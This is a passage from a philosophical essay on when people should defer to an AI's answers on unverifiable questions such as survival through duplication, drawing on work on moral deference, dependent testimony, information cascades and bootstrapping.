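Sreenivasan's reply is less helpful to the philosophers who read the AI's essay, because understanding is often available to them. The essay gives reasons, and the AI will explain any step as often as they like. A reader who follows the explanations and finds them convincing no longer has to defer. Sreenivasan also considers only one decision at a time. He loses very little understanding by asking Gina about one cousin, but someone who consults an AI about every moral question may never develop the judgment to answer any of them. She could then truthfully say each time that understanding wasn't available to her.

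The value of understanding gives the philosopher a reason to keep thinking about survival, and perhaps to regret having to rely on the AI, but it gives her no reason to think the AI's answer is less likely to be true.

### Deferring about what the evidence supports

Much of the dispute about survival concerns how to weigh evidence, such as how much our feeling that a duplicate built somewhere else is a new person should count against the AI's conclusion. The philosopher could ask the AI that too. Palmira (2020) argues in *Expert Deference about the Epistemic and Its Metaepistemological Significance* that deference about such matters, which include what someone knows and what it is rational to believe, can be as suspicious as deference about morality.

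In his main example, three people, John, Ann and Joanie, are in a room. Joanie believes there are five. John wonders whether her belief amounts to knowledge, asks Ann, whom he considers an expert on such things, and accepts her answer that it doesn't. It is natural to wonder why he asked, since he can count the people in the room as well as Ann can, and nobody can know something false.

Other cases of deference seem innocent because the person consulted has more information or less bias. John may ask Ann whether Mary ought to believe that all swans are white, if Ann knows about the black swans of Australia and he doesn't. He may also ask her whether a colleague he dislikes is a trustworthy source of office news, because she has nothing against the man.

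Palmira explains the difference by saying that John and Ann are *epistemic peers*, meaning that they have the same evidence and are equally thoughtful, sincere and free from bias. It isn't rational to replace your opinion with a peer's. Even philosophers who think that you should revise your view when a peer disagrees would have you move only partway toward the peer's. In *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, Davia and Palmira (2015) had already given the same explanation of why moral deference seems suspicious. Palmira rejects the alternative explanation that John fails to understand why Joanie doesn't know. If understanding were part of what defines judgments about knowledge and evidence, a judgment that John took from Ann wouldn't be a judgment of that kind, which seems absurd. If it were enough to seek understanding most of the time, John could have met that standard already,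 and his question to Ann would still look odd.

On this account, deferring to an AI about how to weigh evidence is suspicious only if the AI is no better equipped than the person who defers. A philosopher with good grounds for thinking the AI more careful and less biased than she is would be like John when he asks about the colleague he dislikes. Palmira also considers a version of the story in which John has misleading evidence that Ann is his superior, and says that John still has most reason to treat her as a peer, because she is one. But John can't tell that his evidence is misleading, and it is hard to see what he did wrong in following it. A philosopher who overestimated an AI's philosophical ability because it was brilliant in other fields would deserve the same sympathy.

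Careful, unbiased thinking may not settle how much weight a feeling about duplicates deserves. Two equally careful thinkers can weigh it differently, just as two AIs in Shulman's proposed contest could tie on every checkable question and still disagree about survival. If the philosopher and the AI differ only in how they weigh that feeling, she has no more reason to adopt its weighting than it has to adopt hers.

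### Would people recognise good AI philosophy?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety, worries that people often can't recognise good philosophy. He has compared the problem with the malformed hands in early AI-generated pictures. Anybody can see that a hand has six fingers, so developers knew they had something to fix. But a bad argument about personal identity may look fine to most readers, and philosophers from different traditions disagree even about what a good argument looks like. Wei Dai fears that AIs will seem to improve at philosophy without improving enough, and that it will then be hard to persuade people not to trust them. In an interview with Forethought, he discussed whether the wisdom of the leading AIs will inevitably lag dangerously behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science. He also discussed whether people must solve *metaphilosophy*,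 the problem of what philosophy is and how it reaches answers, before they can trust AIs on questions about the long-run future.

Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful in his guest essay for the same organisation. He gives odds of about 60% that AIs could in principle find the correct answers to major moral questions, though he doesn't say when people might build such AIs. Even if AIs fail at this, he thinks they will probably come closer to the right answers than humans do. He points out that philosophy needs almost no experiments, so AIs could make progress without waiting for experimental results. They could also put an enormous amount of thought into finding better ways to do philosophy. And since humans evolved some philosophical ability without being selected for it, he expects developers who deliberately pursue it to achieve more.

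He takes seriously the possibility that an AI without feelings would miss something, since a being that had never been in pain might not see why pain is bad. He replies that AIs trained on human writing will probably pick up human intuitions, as current models have picked up the intuition that pain is bad, and that if consciousness proves necessary, people should build conscious AIs to do the moral thinking. The first reply works best where humans already agree. An AI that learned from our writing that pain is bad has learned to share our judgment, which doesn't show that it could correct us where we are wrong.

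The 60% is his own estimate, with no calculation behind it. It concerns what people could someday build, not the probability that any existing AI is right about survival. The claim that AIs will come closer to the truth than humans also doesn't settle whether a user should defer on a particular question, since an AI that judges better overall can still judge worse about duplicates.

Bentham's Bulldog and Wei Dai disagree most directly about whether people can recognise better philosophy than they can produce. Bentham's Bulldog thinks they usually can, and he proposes a ladder of AI graders that relies on this. Many readers can tell that Parfit was doing excellent philosophy, though they couldn't have written his books. But they can say the same of philosophers who reject his conclusions, so they are recognising skill, and a highly skilled philosopher can still be wrong. Wei Dai's worry is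 therefore hard to dismiss even if readers are good at telling strong arguments from weak ones. Bentham's Bulldog allows for this himself when he says that an ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian might be equally good philosophers.

### Does it matter who wrote the argument?

Readers who can't fully assess an argument may look to its author for guidance. In July 2026 Eric Schwitzgebel argued that philosophy journals should reject papers written by AI, partly because an expert human's authorship is evidence that a view is worth thinking about. He holds that this would be true even if an AI had produced exactly the same text. He thinks an expert who writes her own sentences draws on sensitivities she may not know she has.

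In the discussion at Daily Nous, Dale Miller objected that a paper in the journal *Ethics* has already passed demanding reviewers, which is such strong evidence of its quality that the author's identity hardly matters. A commenter called Grumpy Logician replied that even top journals publish papers of very uneven quality, and that the author has usually thought about the topic far longer than any reviewer. Miller answered that this helps only if you know something about the author. He wasn't sure how much more inclined he should be to read a paper by an unknown human than one by an AI.

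Eli Alshanetsky agreed with Schwitzgebel about the value of an expert's own words but doubted that journals could enforce the rule. Journals have no public way to verify who wrote a text, so editors would have to rely on pledges, hunches, or knowing the author, which would end anonymous review. Matthew Braham had tested colleagues on spotting AI-written text, and their success rates ranged from 53% to 66%. Another commenter scored 75% but objected that the test used short hotel reviews, which are formulaic whoever writes them.

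Braham also asked whether a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, would not be worth reading if an AI wrote it. When a mathematician used an AI model to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem, Braham pointed out that others had started checking the result, and he asked why philosophers should behave differently. Patrick Lin replied that most philosophical claims can't be checked this way, so a reader of AI philosophy may waste her time. Braham answered that philosophers can check some results, such as whether Kant's different statements of his moral law are equivalent. That is true, but they have no similar way to check whether a person survives duplication.

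Checking also helps with filtering. Kenny Easwaran recounted a conversation with someone at OpenAI who had generated about 1,000 mathematical papers in a few weeks. Several dozen appeared to solve open problems that people cared about, and only about ten were worth reading. A philosopher facing 1,000 AI essays on personal identity could not begin by discarding those with invalid proofs, so evidence about the author is more useful to her than to a mathematician.

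Schwitzgebel's argument is about which views deserve attention, and it doesn't imply that a view is false, or even improbable, if an AI wrote it down. Human authorship is also an imperfect sign of independent judgment. A philosopher could adopt an AI's conclusion because she trusts the AI, and then write the whole defence herself. Her readers would get the expert prose that Schwitzgebel values, but her endorsement would still be deferential.

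### Acting, believing and testifying

The philosopher advising the ministry may have to use the AI's answer in three different ways: to recommend a decision, to form her own opinion, and to speak as an expert when others ask what she thinks.

The decision should depend mostly on how likely the AI is to be right and how bad a mistake would be. Suppose she was undecided about survival, the AI's opinion raised her credence to 70%, and she cares only about keeping patients alive. If ordinary treatment gives a patient a 10% chance of living, she should prefer the machine with or without the AI's opinion. If he is healthy and only wants to save a few hours' travel, she should refuse either way. The AI's opinion changes her recommendation only in intermediate cases, such as when ordinary treatment gives him a 60% chance. McGrath's doubts about identifying a moral expert matter directly in such cases,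 because the 70% depends on how much she trusts the AI. The patient has little reason to care whether she understands the AI's answer.

A single error by the AI could also affect every case, a danger that doctors and forecasters seldom face. If the AI is wrong about survival, the machine kills everyone who uses it, whereas a forecaster who is wrong about Tuesday may be right about Wednesday. For 100 patients, 70% confidence means a 70% chance that all of them survive duplication and a 30% chance that none does, not that about 70 will live. A ministry could reasonably refuse that risk for a whole country even if it would let a single patient take it.

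When she forms her own opinion, her credence should move only so far, because a better judge is hard to find and, as Palmira points out, a peer deserves only partial deference. She can be 70% sure that the person survives without understanding why, provided she doesn't mistake this for having worked it out. She could also *accept* the answer in Finn Dellsén's sense, treating it as settled for some purpose without believing it.

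A philosopher's own understanding matters most when she testifies. A ministry that asks for her view expects her own reasons, since it could ask the AI directly and may already have done so. If she can't defend the answer without appealing to the AI's reliability, she should say so, even if she is right to be confident and to recommend the AI. She could tell the ministry that she would follow the AI here but has not been able to settle the question herself.

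## What a deferential endorsement adds to the case for a claim

If the philosopher gives the ministry the AI's answer as her own without mentioning the AI, officials who have already read the AI's essay may think they have two opinions in favour of survival. Barnett describes a simpler version of this mistake in *Belief Dependence*. You are cheating in a logic exam. Anna has answered not-p, Beth and Chad have answered p, and all three are about equally good at logic. Other things being equal, you should go with p. But if you saw Chad copy from Beth, you really have one opinion on each side and no reason to prefer either.

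This verdict rests on the principle that an opinion which depends wholly on another adds nothing to it. Philosophers on opposite sides of the debate about how to respond to disagreement accept this principle. Barnett reports that Elga thinks a further opinion should move you only to the extent that it is independent of those you have already taken into account, and that Elga calls this "completely uncontroversial". Thomas Kelly, from the opposite camp, agrees that the number of people who share an opinion matters little unless they reached it independently. *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a Portuguese survey of the debate by Alves and Posselt, quotes his example that the intellectual case for a religion would be no stronger today if its followers had had twice as many children.

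### Goldman's uncritical follower

Goldman proves the principle for a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Let X mean that the guru believes a claim H, and Y that a follower believes it. The likelihood ratio of the two beliefs together is a product:

[P(X | H) / P(X | not-H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not-H)]

The first factor measures how strongly the guru's belief alone supports H, and the second measures how much the follower's agreement adds. A blind follower is certain to agree with the guru whether H is true or false, so the second factor is 1 / 1 and his agreement adds nothing, as does that of any further blind follower.

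The factor can be 1 even if the follower doesn't always go along with the guru. He might go along only 80% of the time, or 40%, as long as he is just as likely to do so when the guru is wrong as when the guru is right. Goldman calls such a person a *non-discriminating reflector*. He may still be very reliable, since someone who always copies a reliable guru is exactly as reliable as the guru. Goldman uses this point against a model by Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner, which gives everyone whose opinion is better than a random guess some weight of their own, so that a guru could strengthen his case by recruiting followers.

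For a follower's agreement to count as evidence, he must be more likely to agree when the guru is right than when the guru is wrong. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. The follower may reach his belief without the guru, like a second eyewitness. Or he may listen to the guru's reasons, think of objections the guru never considered, and find that they fail. Philosophers who read the AI's essay and then judge it are an example of the second. Their endorsements can therefore be evidence for its conclusion even though they all started from the AI's argument, provided that they would have been less likely to endorse a false conclusion.

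### Followers who choose whom to follow

In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2007) denies that Goldman's principle is always true. According to Alves and Posselt, his reason is that people usually don't pick their gurus at random. Suppose several sensible people repeat a meteorologist's forecast because they know her record. Even if they are bad at predicting the weather, they may be good at judging meteorologists, in which case their agreement gives you a further reason to believe the forecast. Coady calls this ability to judge experts *meta-expertise*.

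Alexandra (2014), in a review of Coady's *What to Believe Now*, finds the argument persuasive and applies it to climate change. Even if most climate scientists had not examined the evidence themselves and took a few colleagues' word that humans are warming the planet, they would know which colleagues to trust. A layperson could then reasonably follow the majority.

Some invented figures show how much this could add to the case for survival. Suppose the third party has no view of her own about duplication and thinks the AI is equally likely to be reliable, meaning right about such questions 90% of the time, or useless, meaning right half the time. The AI's answer makes her 70% sure that the person survives. Then a philosopher endorses the answer purely on the AI's authority. This philosopher would defer to a reliable AI 80% of the time and to a useless one 40% of the time, and would otherwise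 say nothing. The endorsement doubles the odds that the AI is reliable, so the third party should now be about 77% sure of survival. A second philosopher who vetted the AI separately would bring her to 82%. No number of such philosophers could take her past 90%, because their endorsements are evidence only about the AI's reliability, and even a reliable AI is right only 90% of the time.

From the third party's point of view, the philosopher is about 1.4 times as likely to endorse the AI's answer if it is true as if it is false, because a true answer is more likely to have come from a reliable AI. She therefore isn't a non-discriminating reflector, so her case doesn't refute Goldman's proof. Coady's examples show that people who defer sensibly often don't meet Goldman's definition of such a reflector, but an endorsement from someone who does still adds nothing to the case for a claim.

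Coady makes a similar case for rumours. People tend to pass on only the rumours they find plausible, so a rumour that has spread widely is one that many people found plausible. Alexandra replies that what people find plausible depends on what else they believe. In medieval Europe, anti-Semitic communities readily believed and repeated the blood libel. He does mention research finding that workplace rumours tend to be accurate and become more accurate as they spread. But colleagues have a stake in whether a rumour is true, some of them can check it, and they know who among them is unreliable. Philosophers who pass on an AI's conclusion about survival can't check it in this way, so they may filter out answers that seem implausible rather than answers that are false.

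Lackey gives a different argument against the principle. She distinguishes people who depend on a source *autonomously* from people who merely parrot it. Those who depend on it autonomously assess its reliability, watch for signs of error and compare what it says with their other beliefs. Alves and Posselt illustrate this with a pizza that may have poisoned a man who can't eat gluten. Two food analysts test it. Catarina finds gluten and Daniel doesn't. A third analyst, Abigail, hasn't tested the pizza, but she knows Catarina's work and sides with her. On Lackey's view, Abigail's opinion has weight of its own, because she would have withheld it if Catarina had seemed careless or had said something at odds with what Abigail knows about food analysis.

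Lackey agrees that Abigail's opinion would be worthless if she had merely parroted Catarina. But Lackey thinks we can explain this without a principle about dependence. Someone who would repeat anything she heard isn't forming beliefs rationally, and so isn't an epistemic peer of the other two analysts.

Barnett answers that this depends on what makes people peers. If peers are people who are equally likely to be *rational*, someone who just repeats another person's opinions is nobody's peer. But if peers are people who are equally likely to be *accurate*, someone who repeats a good analyst's opinions is her peer, and Lackey can't explain why his opinion adds nothing. Barnett also gives an example in which everyone is equally rational and the number of people who agree still doesn't matter.

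### Could you have predicted the agreement?

Barnett imagines two methods of telling a chick's sex, one by its head movements and one by its strut. Each is right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies either. Dawn uses the first method and judges a chick to be female. Millions of other people use the second and judge it to be male. You should be about 50% sure that it is male, not 99.9999%. Without Dawn's judgment, you should be 90% sure that it is male, whether you had heard from one user of the second method or from millions.

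These people haven't copied one another, and may all have discovered the method separately. So copying isn't necessary for the kind of dependence that makes extra opinions worthless. Twenty philosophers could be in the same position if each gave the AI's essay to the same second AI, without telling the others, and reported its verdict.

Barnett's explanation is that once you know what one of the millions thinks, you can predict what the rest will think. He calls one person's opinion *completely dependent* on another's if, setting aside what the first person actually concluded, you could be rationally certain that they would hold that opinion given what the other person thinks. Whether an opinion is dependent in this sense varies with what you know about how the person formed it.

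He tests the account on several versions of the exam. Suppose Beth is right five times in six, so her answer alone makes you 83% sure of p. The table gives the effect of Chad's agreement under different assumptions about how Chad works. The figures for double-checking also assume that he never changes a right answer to a wrong one.

| How Chad answers | Chance he agrees if Beth is right | Chance he agrees if Beth is wrong | Likelihood ratio of his agreement | Your credence in p |
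|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies Beth blindly | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Rolls a die, copies Beth unless it shows six, and otherwise writes the opposite | 5/6 | 5/6 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Copies Beth, but finds and corrects half of her mistakes | 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 0.91 |
| Works alone and is right five times in six | 5/6 | 1/6 | 5 | 0.96 |
| Is right five times in six, but never makes the same mistake as Beth | 4/5 | 0 | unlimited | 1 |

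Double-checking makes Chad's agreement valuable only because it might have led him to disagree. If you know he never changes an answer after checking it, you can predict his agreement as surely as if he had copied blindly. Similarly, if a philosopher spends a week on the AI's essay but would endorse it whatever flaws she found, her endorsement adds nothing to the case for its claims.

Chad might also vet Beth instead of her answer. He finds out how good she is at logic in general, and copies her if he is satisfied. Lackey uses a case like this against the dependence principle, but Barnett distinguishes two versions of it. If you don't know how the vetting turned out, you can infer from Chad's agreement that it probably went well, so his agreement supports p. If you already know that he found Beth trustworthy, his agreement adds no further support. You would have just as much reason to trust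 Beth's answer if Chad fell ill and missed the exam. This seems to be the right reply to Coady as well. Once the third party knows that a philosopher has vetted the AI and decided to follow it, the philosopher's endorsement gives her no further reason to believe the claim.

The version with the die is a problem for the idea that predictability is what matters. Chad is right 72% of the time and you can't be certain he will agree with Beth, yet his answer is worthless to anyone who has seen hers, because it adds only information about a die. Barnett accepts this and explains it as a mixture of dependence and irrelevant noise. Goldman's test handles the case without that addition, because Chad is equally likely to agree with Beth whether she is right or wrong. So an agreement is worthless if you were certain of it in advance, but it can also be worthless if you weren't.

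An opinion can depend on a group without depending on any one member. In another of Barnett's cases, Dawn looks at the answers of three friends who work independently and writes down the most common one. If each friend is right five times in six, she will be right about 93% of the time, more often than any of them. Yet her answer adds no evidence for someone who has seen all three of theirs. Likewise, a philosopher who consults three AIs and reports the majority view adds no evidence for a reader who has consulted them too.

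Two people's answers about p are independent if, supposing p is true, one person's answer doesn't make the other's more or less likely, and the same holds supposing p is false. Independent answers can still agree often. Two students who are each right five times in six will agree at least two thirds of the time, because both are usually right. Students who never copy can still give answers that aren't independent if their teacher explained some topics clearly and others badly, since they will tend to get the same questions wrong. Philosophers who learned about personal identity from the same thought experiments could also tend to make the same mistakes.

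The last row of the table is an extreme case, but milder cases are realistic. Two people with complementary skills may rarely make the same mistake, which would make their agreement stronger evidence than agreement between two equally reliable people whose errors are independent. An endorsement would be especially valuable from a philosopher who is strong where the AI is weak.

Barnett adds that we should ask about particular opinions, not about people in general. Suppose Beth writes her credence beside each answer, and it never exceeds 0.9. Chad copies her answer whenever he sees 0.9 and otherwise solves the problem himself. His agreement then adds nothing to the case for her most confident answers, but it does add something to the case for the others. If philosophers likewise check an AI's argument only when the AI sounds unsure, their endorsements will be least informative when the AI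 is most confident.

The case closest to the AI's essay is about persuasion. Beth invents an argument and Chad finds it convincing, while Anna has an argument she hasn't tried on anyone. To find out how much Chad's agreement adds, Barnett asks how likely Beth was to persuade him with a good argument and how likely with a bad one. If she is so charismatic that he would have agreed either way, his agreement adds very little.

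### The value of an endorsement that may be deferential

Since the third party usually can't tell whether a philosopher checked the argument or deferred, let d be the probability that the philosopher deferred, in which case she was certain to endorse the AI's conclusion. With probability 1 − d she judged the essay for herself, and then she endorses a true conclusion with probability h and a false one with probability f. Suppose also that the truth of the conclusion makes no difference to whether she defers. Then

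P(she endorses it | it is true) = d + (1 − d)h

P(she endorses it | it is false) = d + (1 − d)f

Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio of her endorsement, for someone who already knows what the AI concluded:

(d + (1 − d)h) / (d + (1 − d)f)

This is the follower's factor in Goldman's product, averaged over two kinds of follower. The table uses h = 0.9 and f = 0.3, meaning that careful readers accept 90% of true conclusions and 30% of false ones. The third column raises the ratio to the tenth power, which is correct only if the readers decide separately whether to defer and make their mistakes independently.

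| Chance of deferring, d | One endorsement | Ten endorsements, independent mistakes | Ten endorsements, some shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 59,049 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.46 | 44 | 4.9 |
| 0.9 | 1.06 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If ten careful readers all endorsed the conclusion, even someone who had started out thinking it very improbable should become nearly certain of it. But if each reader had a 90% chance of having deferred to the AI, all ten endorsements together would be weaker evidence than one from a reader who certainly had not deferred.

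More accurate readers would strengthen the case only slightly. Even if those who checked never made a mistake (h = 1 and f = 0), the ratio would be 1/d. At d = 0.9, that is 1.11 for one endorsement and about 2.9 for ten.

The last column assumes that one false argument in five is so well made that careful readers accept it as often as a sound one, and that they accept the rest 15% of the time. A single reader still accepts 30% of false conclusions. But ten endorsements from readers who all checked are now worth only 5, and a thousand would be worth no more, because a deceptive argument would also have persuaded most of those readers. One in five may be too low for an AI that writes more persuasively than any human.

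Readers may also defer together. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the profession has come to trust the AI and everybody defers, and a 50% chance that everybody checks. One endorsement still multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 1.46. Ten endorsements would multiply them by 44 if readers deferred independently, but here they multiply them by only about 1.35, because unanimity is a sign that everyone deferred.

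In this model, only a reader who checked can refuse, so the likelihood ratio of a refusal is (1 − h) / (1 − f) = 0.1 / 0.7, or one seventh, whatever the probability d of deferring. If nobody deferred, the eighteen endorsements and two refusals together multiply the odds of survival by nearly eight million. If each philosopher had a 90% chance of deferring, the eighteen endorsements together multiply the odds by about 3, while the two refusals divide them by 49. A third party who was 70% sure of survival on the AI's word should then drop to about 13%. The overall count becomes evidence against survival once d exceeds roughly 0.69.

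She shouldn't apply the last figure mechanically, because it assumes that she knows d. Two refusals might instead mean that more of the philosophers checked than she had thought. But the figure shows that a large majority can be evidence against a claim when nearly everyone would have agreed anyway.

### Information cascades

So far, the philosophers have read the essay without seeing one another's verdicts. If they publish their verdicts one after another, later readers have a reason to defer to earlier readers too. In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described the result, an information cascade, in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. People in a cascade reasonably follow those before them whatever their own evidence suggests, so others can no longer infer that evidence from their choices.

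For now, we ignore the AI's authority and assume that survival has a 50% chance. Each reader forms an impression of the argument that is right 70% of the time, independently of the others' impressions, and announces only whether she endorses the conclusion. If the reasons on each side balance exactly, she follows her own impression.

The first two readers find the argument convincing and endorse its conclusion. The third finds it unconvincing, but she can work out that both her predecessors had favourable impressions. Each favourable impression multiplies the odds by 7/3, and her own unfavourable one divides them by the same amount. That leaves odds of 7 to 3 in favour, so she endorses the conclusion too. The fourth reader knows that she would have endorsed it whatever her own impression, so he learns nothing from her endorsement. He is in the same position she was in, and he also endorses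 the conclusion, as does everyone after him.

Twenty unanimous endorsements would then have a combined likelihood ratio of 49/9, or about 5.4, the same as the first two alone. Twenty independent favourable impressions would have had a ratio of about 23 million. With these figures, between 15% and 16% of cascades also settle on the false answer, and later readers don't correct it, however many of them privately doubt it.

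No reader in this story is gullible. The third reader is more likely to be right if she endorses the conclusion than if she follows her own impression. But her endorsement hides her doubts from people who come after her and would have benefited from knowing about them.

A trusted AI can start the cascade before any philosopher has spoken. Suppose everyone knows that the AI is right 90% of the time. Twenty philosophers read its argument, each of whom is right 70% of the time and makes mistakes independently of the AI and of the others. A philosopher who finds the argument unconvincing should still put the odds at 27 to 7 in favour of its conclusion. All twenty therefore endorse the conclusion whatever they make of the argument, and the third party learns nothing from their endorsements. If the conclusion were true, typically about fourteen of them would have found the argument convincing and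 six would not. Had they reported those impressions, they would have multiplied the odds that the conclusion is true by about 880.

Bikhchandani and his colleagues also pointed out that cascades are fragile. So little evidence supports the consensus that a modest amount of new public evidence can overturn it. Coady rejects Goldman's principle, but he draws on this literature at the end of his paper and grants that the principle points towards an important truth. A cascade fits Goldman's description better than Coady's, since the later readers haven't vetted anyone and were bound to agree.

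### Do people discount dependent opinions?

Someone who counts endorsements needs to notice when they are dependent and adjust for it. Experiments suggest that people are better at noticing than at adjusting.

In *Impact of sequential reports with different source dependencies*, Madsen, Connor Desai and Pilditch analysed the answers of 465 people who played an insurance investigator. A warehouse has burned down, and there is a 50% chance of arson. Eric, a forensic expert, reports that it was arson. Two more experts are available: Robert, who has seen Eric's report, and Jimmy, who hasn't. The researchers varied whether these two worked for Eric's company, whether they examined the same evidence, and whether they agreed with him. They asked people which report they would rather read, and then how likely arson was after reading each one.

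Most people wanted to hear from Jimmy, the independent expert. The preference was strongest when the experts shared an employer and examined the same evidence. When Robert and Jimmy had a different employer from Eric and examined different evidence, more people thought that their reports would be equally useful. But people who preferred the independent report didn't give it more weight once they had it. They thought arson more likely when the second expert agreed with Eric and less likely when he disagreed, and Madsen and colleagues conclude that it made no difference whether he had seen Eric's report.

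They call these results mixed, and one of their statistical tests did show an effect of which expert people had read. The design may also have hidden a difference, because everyone read Robert's report first and then had to judge Jimmy's as if they hadn't read Robert's, which is hard to do.

An earlier experiment did find that dependence between reports affects belief. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2018), in *Integrating dependent evidence*, told 200 people about a plane crash that had a 50% chance of being sabotage. Two experts, Bailey and Campbell, each make mistakes 20% of the time when working alone. In one scenario Bailey accidentally saw Campbell's report before writing her own, and in the other she didn't. When both experts reported sabotage, people gave the reports more weight if they were independent, as they should.

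But they also preferred independence where dependence can be an advantage. Suppose that seeing a correct report halves Bailey's error rate to 10%, while seeing a mistaken one doubles it to 40%. Campbell reports no sabotage, and Bailey reads his report but still reports sabotage. The chance of getting these two reports is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 if there was sabotage and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 if there wasn't, so the probability of sabotage is 60%. If Bailey hadn't seen Campbell's report, the two reports would have cancelled out and left the probability at 50%. Her disagreement is stronger evidence because his report could have persuaded her to agree with him. A philosopher who rejects the AI's conclusion after studying its best case for survival may deserve extra attention for the same reason.

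The researchers asked each participant how seeing Campbell's report would change Bailey's error rate, then used that person's estimates, rather than their own figures, to calculate which scenario should give more support. With three possible answers, guessing would be right a third of the time. People chose correctly 46% of the time when the reports agreed, but only 36% of the time when they conflicted and 34% when only Bailey had reported. People did little better than chance in the two harder cases, even though there were only two experts and the description made clear who had seen what.

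Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025), in *The problem of dependency*, distinguish sources that use the same evidence, sources that confer and sources that share a background. They report that laypeople tend to miss how redundant reports become when they rest on the same evidence, but judge the effect of a shared background more accurately. The twenty philosophers have all read the same essay, so even if none of them deferred, an outsider is likely to miss how redundant their endorsements are.

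Pilditch and colleagues also argue that Bayesian networks, the standard tools for such calculations, fail in social networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of which things influence which, with probabilities attached. These tools handle a few witnesses well, but the people we talk to also talk to one another, and the current tools can't represent that adequately even in principle. The formula for a possibly deferential endorsement avoids the problem by treating the readers as separate. If the philosophers have discussed the essay among themselves, the third party can still apply the formula to the first one she hears from, but she can't multiply the ratios for the rest without knowing what they had heard from one another.

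## Why deferential endorsements cannot confirm the AI's reliability

The health ministry may also want to know how good the AI is in general, to decide whether to consult it about other matters. Suppose the AI has written twenty essays, each on a different question that nobody can check, and a different philosopher has read and endorsed each one. Because all twenty answers were endorsed, an official concludes that the AI is very rarely wrong.

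If the philosophers deferred, their endorsements give her no reason to think so:

1. An endorsement is evidence that the AI is reliable only if it is more probable with a reliable AI than with an unreliable one.
2. A philosopher who defers endorses whatever the AI concludes, within a wide range.
3. So she is just as likely to endorse an unreliable AI's conclusion as a reliable one's.
4. The likelihood ratio of her endorsement is therefore 1, and the odds that the AI is reliable stay where they were.

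The first step follows from what evidence is, and the second from what deferring is. The third assumes that the official already knows that the philosophers trust the AI. Their decision to trust the AI may also be evidence, but they made that decision before they read the essays.

### Scoring agreement as accuracy

Suppose the official starts out 70% sure that the AI is reliable (right 90% of the time) rather than useless (right half the time). Proof that one of its answers was correct would multiply the odds that it is reliable by 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8. Proof that twenty were correct would multiply them by 1.8^20, or about 127,000. If she counts twenty endorsements as twenty proven answers, she therefore goes from 70% to more than 99.999% sure. But philosophers who defer would have endorsed all twenty answers whether the AI was reliable or useless, so their endorsements multiply the odds by 1,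 and she should still be 70% sure.

On the next question she will be 90% sure of the AI's answer, when she should be 78% sure (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5). Her mistake will also be hard to undo. Each proven error divides the odds that the AI is reliable by five, because a useless AI makes five times as many errors. After miscounting the endorsements, she would need to see eight proven errors before her confidence in the AI's reliability fell below 70%.

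The table shows how much evidence the endorsements provide if some of the philosophers judged for themselves. As before, a philosopher who does so endorses 90% of true conclusions and 30% of false ones. The last column assumes that the philosophers make their mistakes independently.

| What the official learns about an answer | Probability if the AI is reliable | Probability if it is useless | Factor for one answer | Factor for twenty |
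|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is correct | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 127,000 |
| A philosopher who judged for herself endorsed it | 0.84 | 0.60 | 1.4 | 840 |
| A philosopher endorsed it who had a 50% chance of deferring | 0.92 | 0.80 | 1.15 | 16 |
| A philosopher endorsed it who had a 90% chance of deferring | 0.984 | 0.96 | 1.025 | 1.6 |
| A philosopher who was certain to defer endorsed it | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

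The strength of the evidence also depends on how many separate questions are checked. Eighteen philosophers endorsed the essay on personal identity, but even if they had proved that the person survives, they would have shown only that the AI was right once. That would raise the official's confidence in the AI's reliability from 70% to 81%.

An official who scores deferential endorsements as successes is counting the philosophers' trust a second time. The philosophers endorsed the AI's answers because its reputation led them to trust it. If the ministry then publishes a record of twenty successes, the AI's reputation improves, and the next philosopher seems to have a better reason to defer. Its reputation could keep rising this way for years without anyone testing the AI.

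*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) shows how badly an AI's suggestions can distort a measurement of its accuracy. Crowdworkers labelled 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about vaccines and the pandemic, using a list of twenty themes. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted as correct if at least three of them chose it. The study then compared the language model GPT-4's labels with theirs using an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and reflects both how many of the model's labels were correct and how many of the correct labels it found. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked without help and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions, although its own labels were the same both times. Another model, Llama, went from 0.44 to 0.79 when people had seen Llama's suggestions.

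The workers could reject any suggestion, and they were no faster with suggestions than without, so they don't seem to have been rushing. They also reported understanding the task better. When the interface highlighted GPT-4's labels in advance, the share of those labels that all five workers chose rose from 8% to 38%. Researchers usually take such agreement as a sign that labels are good.

Some of the improvement may be genuine, because the suggestions could have drawn attention to themes people had missed. But the score would also have risen if people had simply gone along with the model, so the increase doesn't show that the improvement was genuine. Specialists might resist suggestions better than crowdworkers do, and both models are now old.

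### A fuel gauge that passes its own test

In 2000 the philosopher Jonathan Vogel described a similar mistake, now known as *bootstrapping*. Roxanne has no idea whether her car's fuel gauge works. One day it reads "full", so she believes the tank is full and concludes that the gauge was right. The next day it reads "¼", so she believes the tank is a quarter full and counts another correct reading. In David James Barnett's version, from *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* (2013), she does this for ten days and then concludes from the gauge's flawless record that it is reliable.

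In Roger White's example, he judges the colour of each card by how it looks to him, notes that every card is the colour it appears to be, and infers that his colour vision must be excellent. Cohen (2010), in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*, points out that someone who tests himself this way knows before he sees the first card that he will pass. Because he can count on this result in advance, it can't confirm anything.

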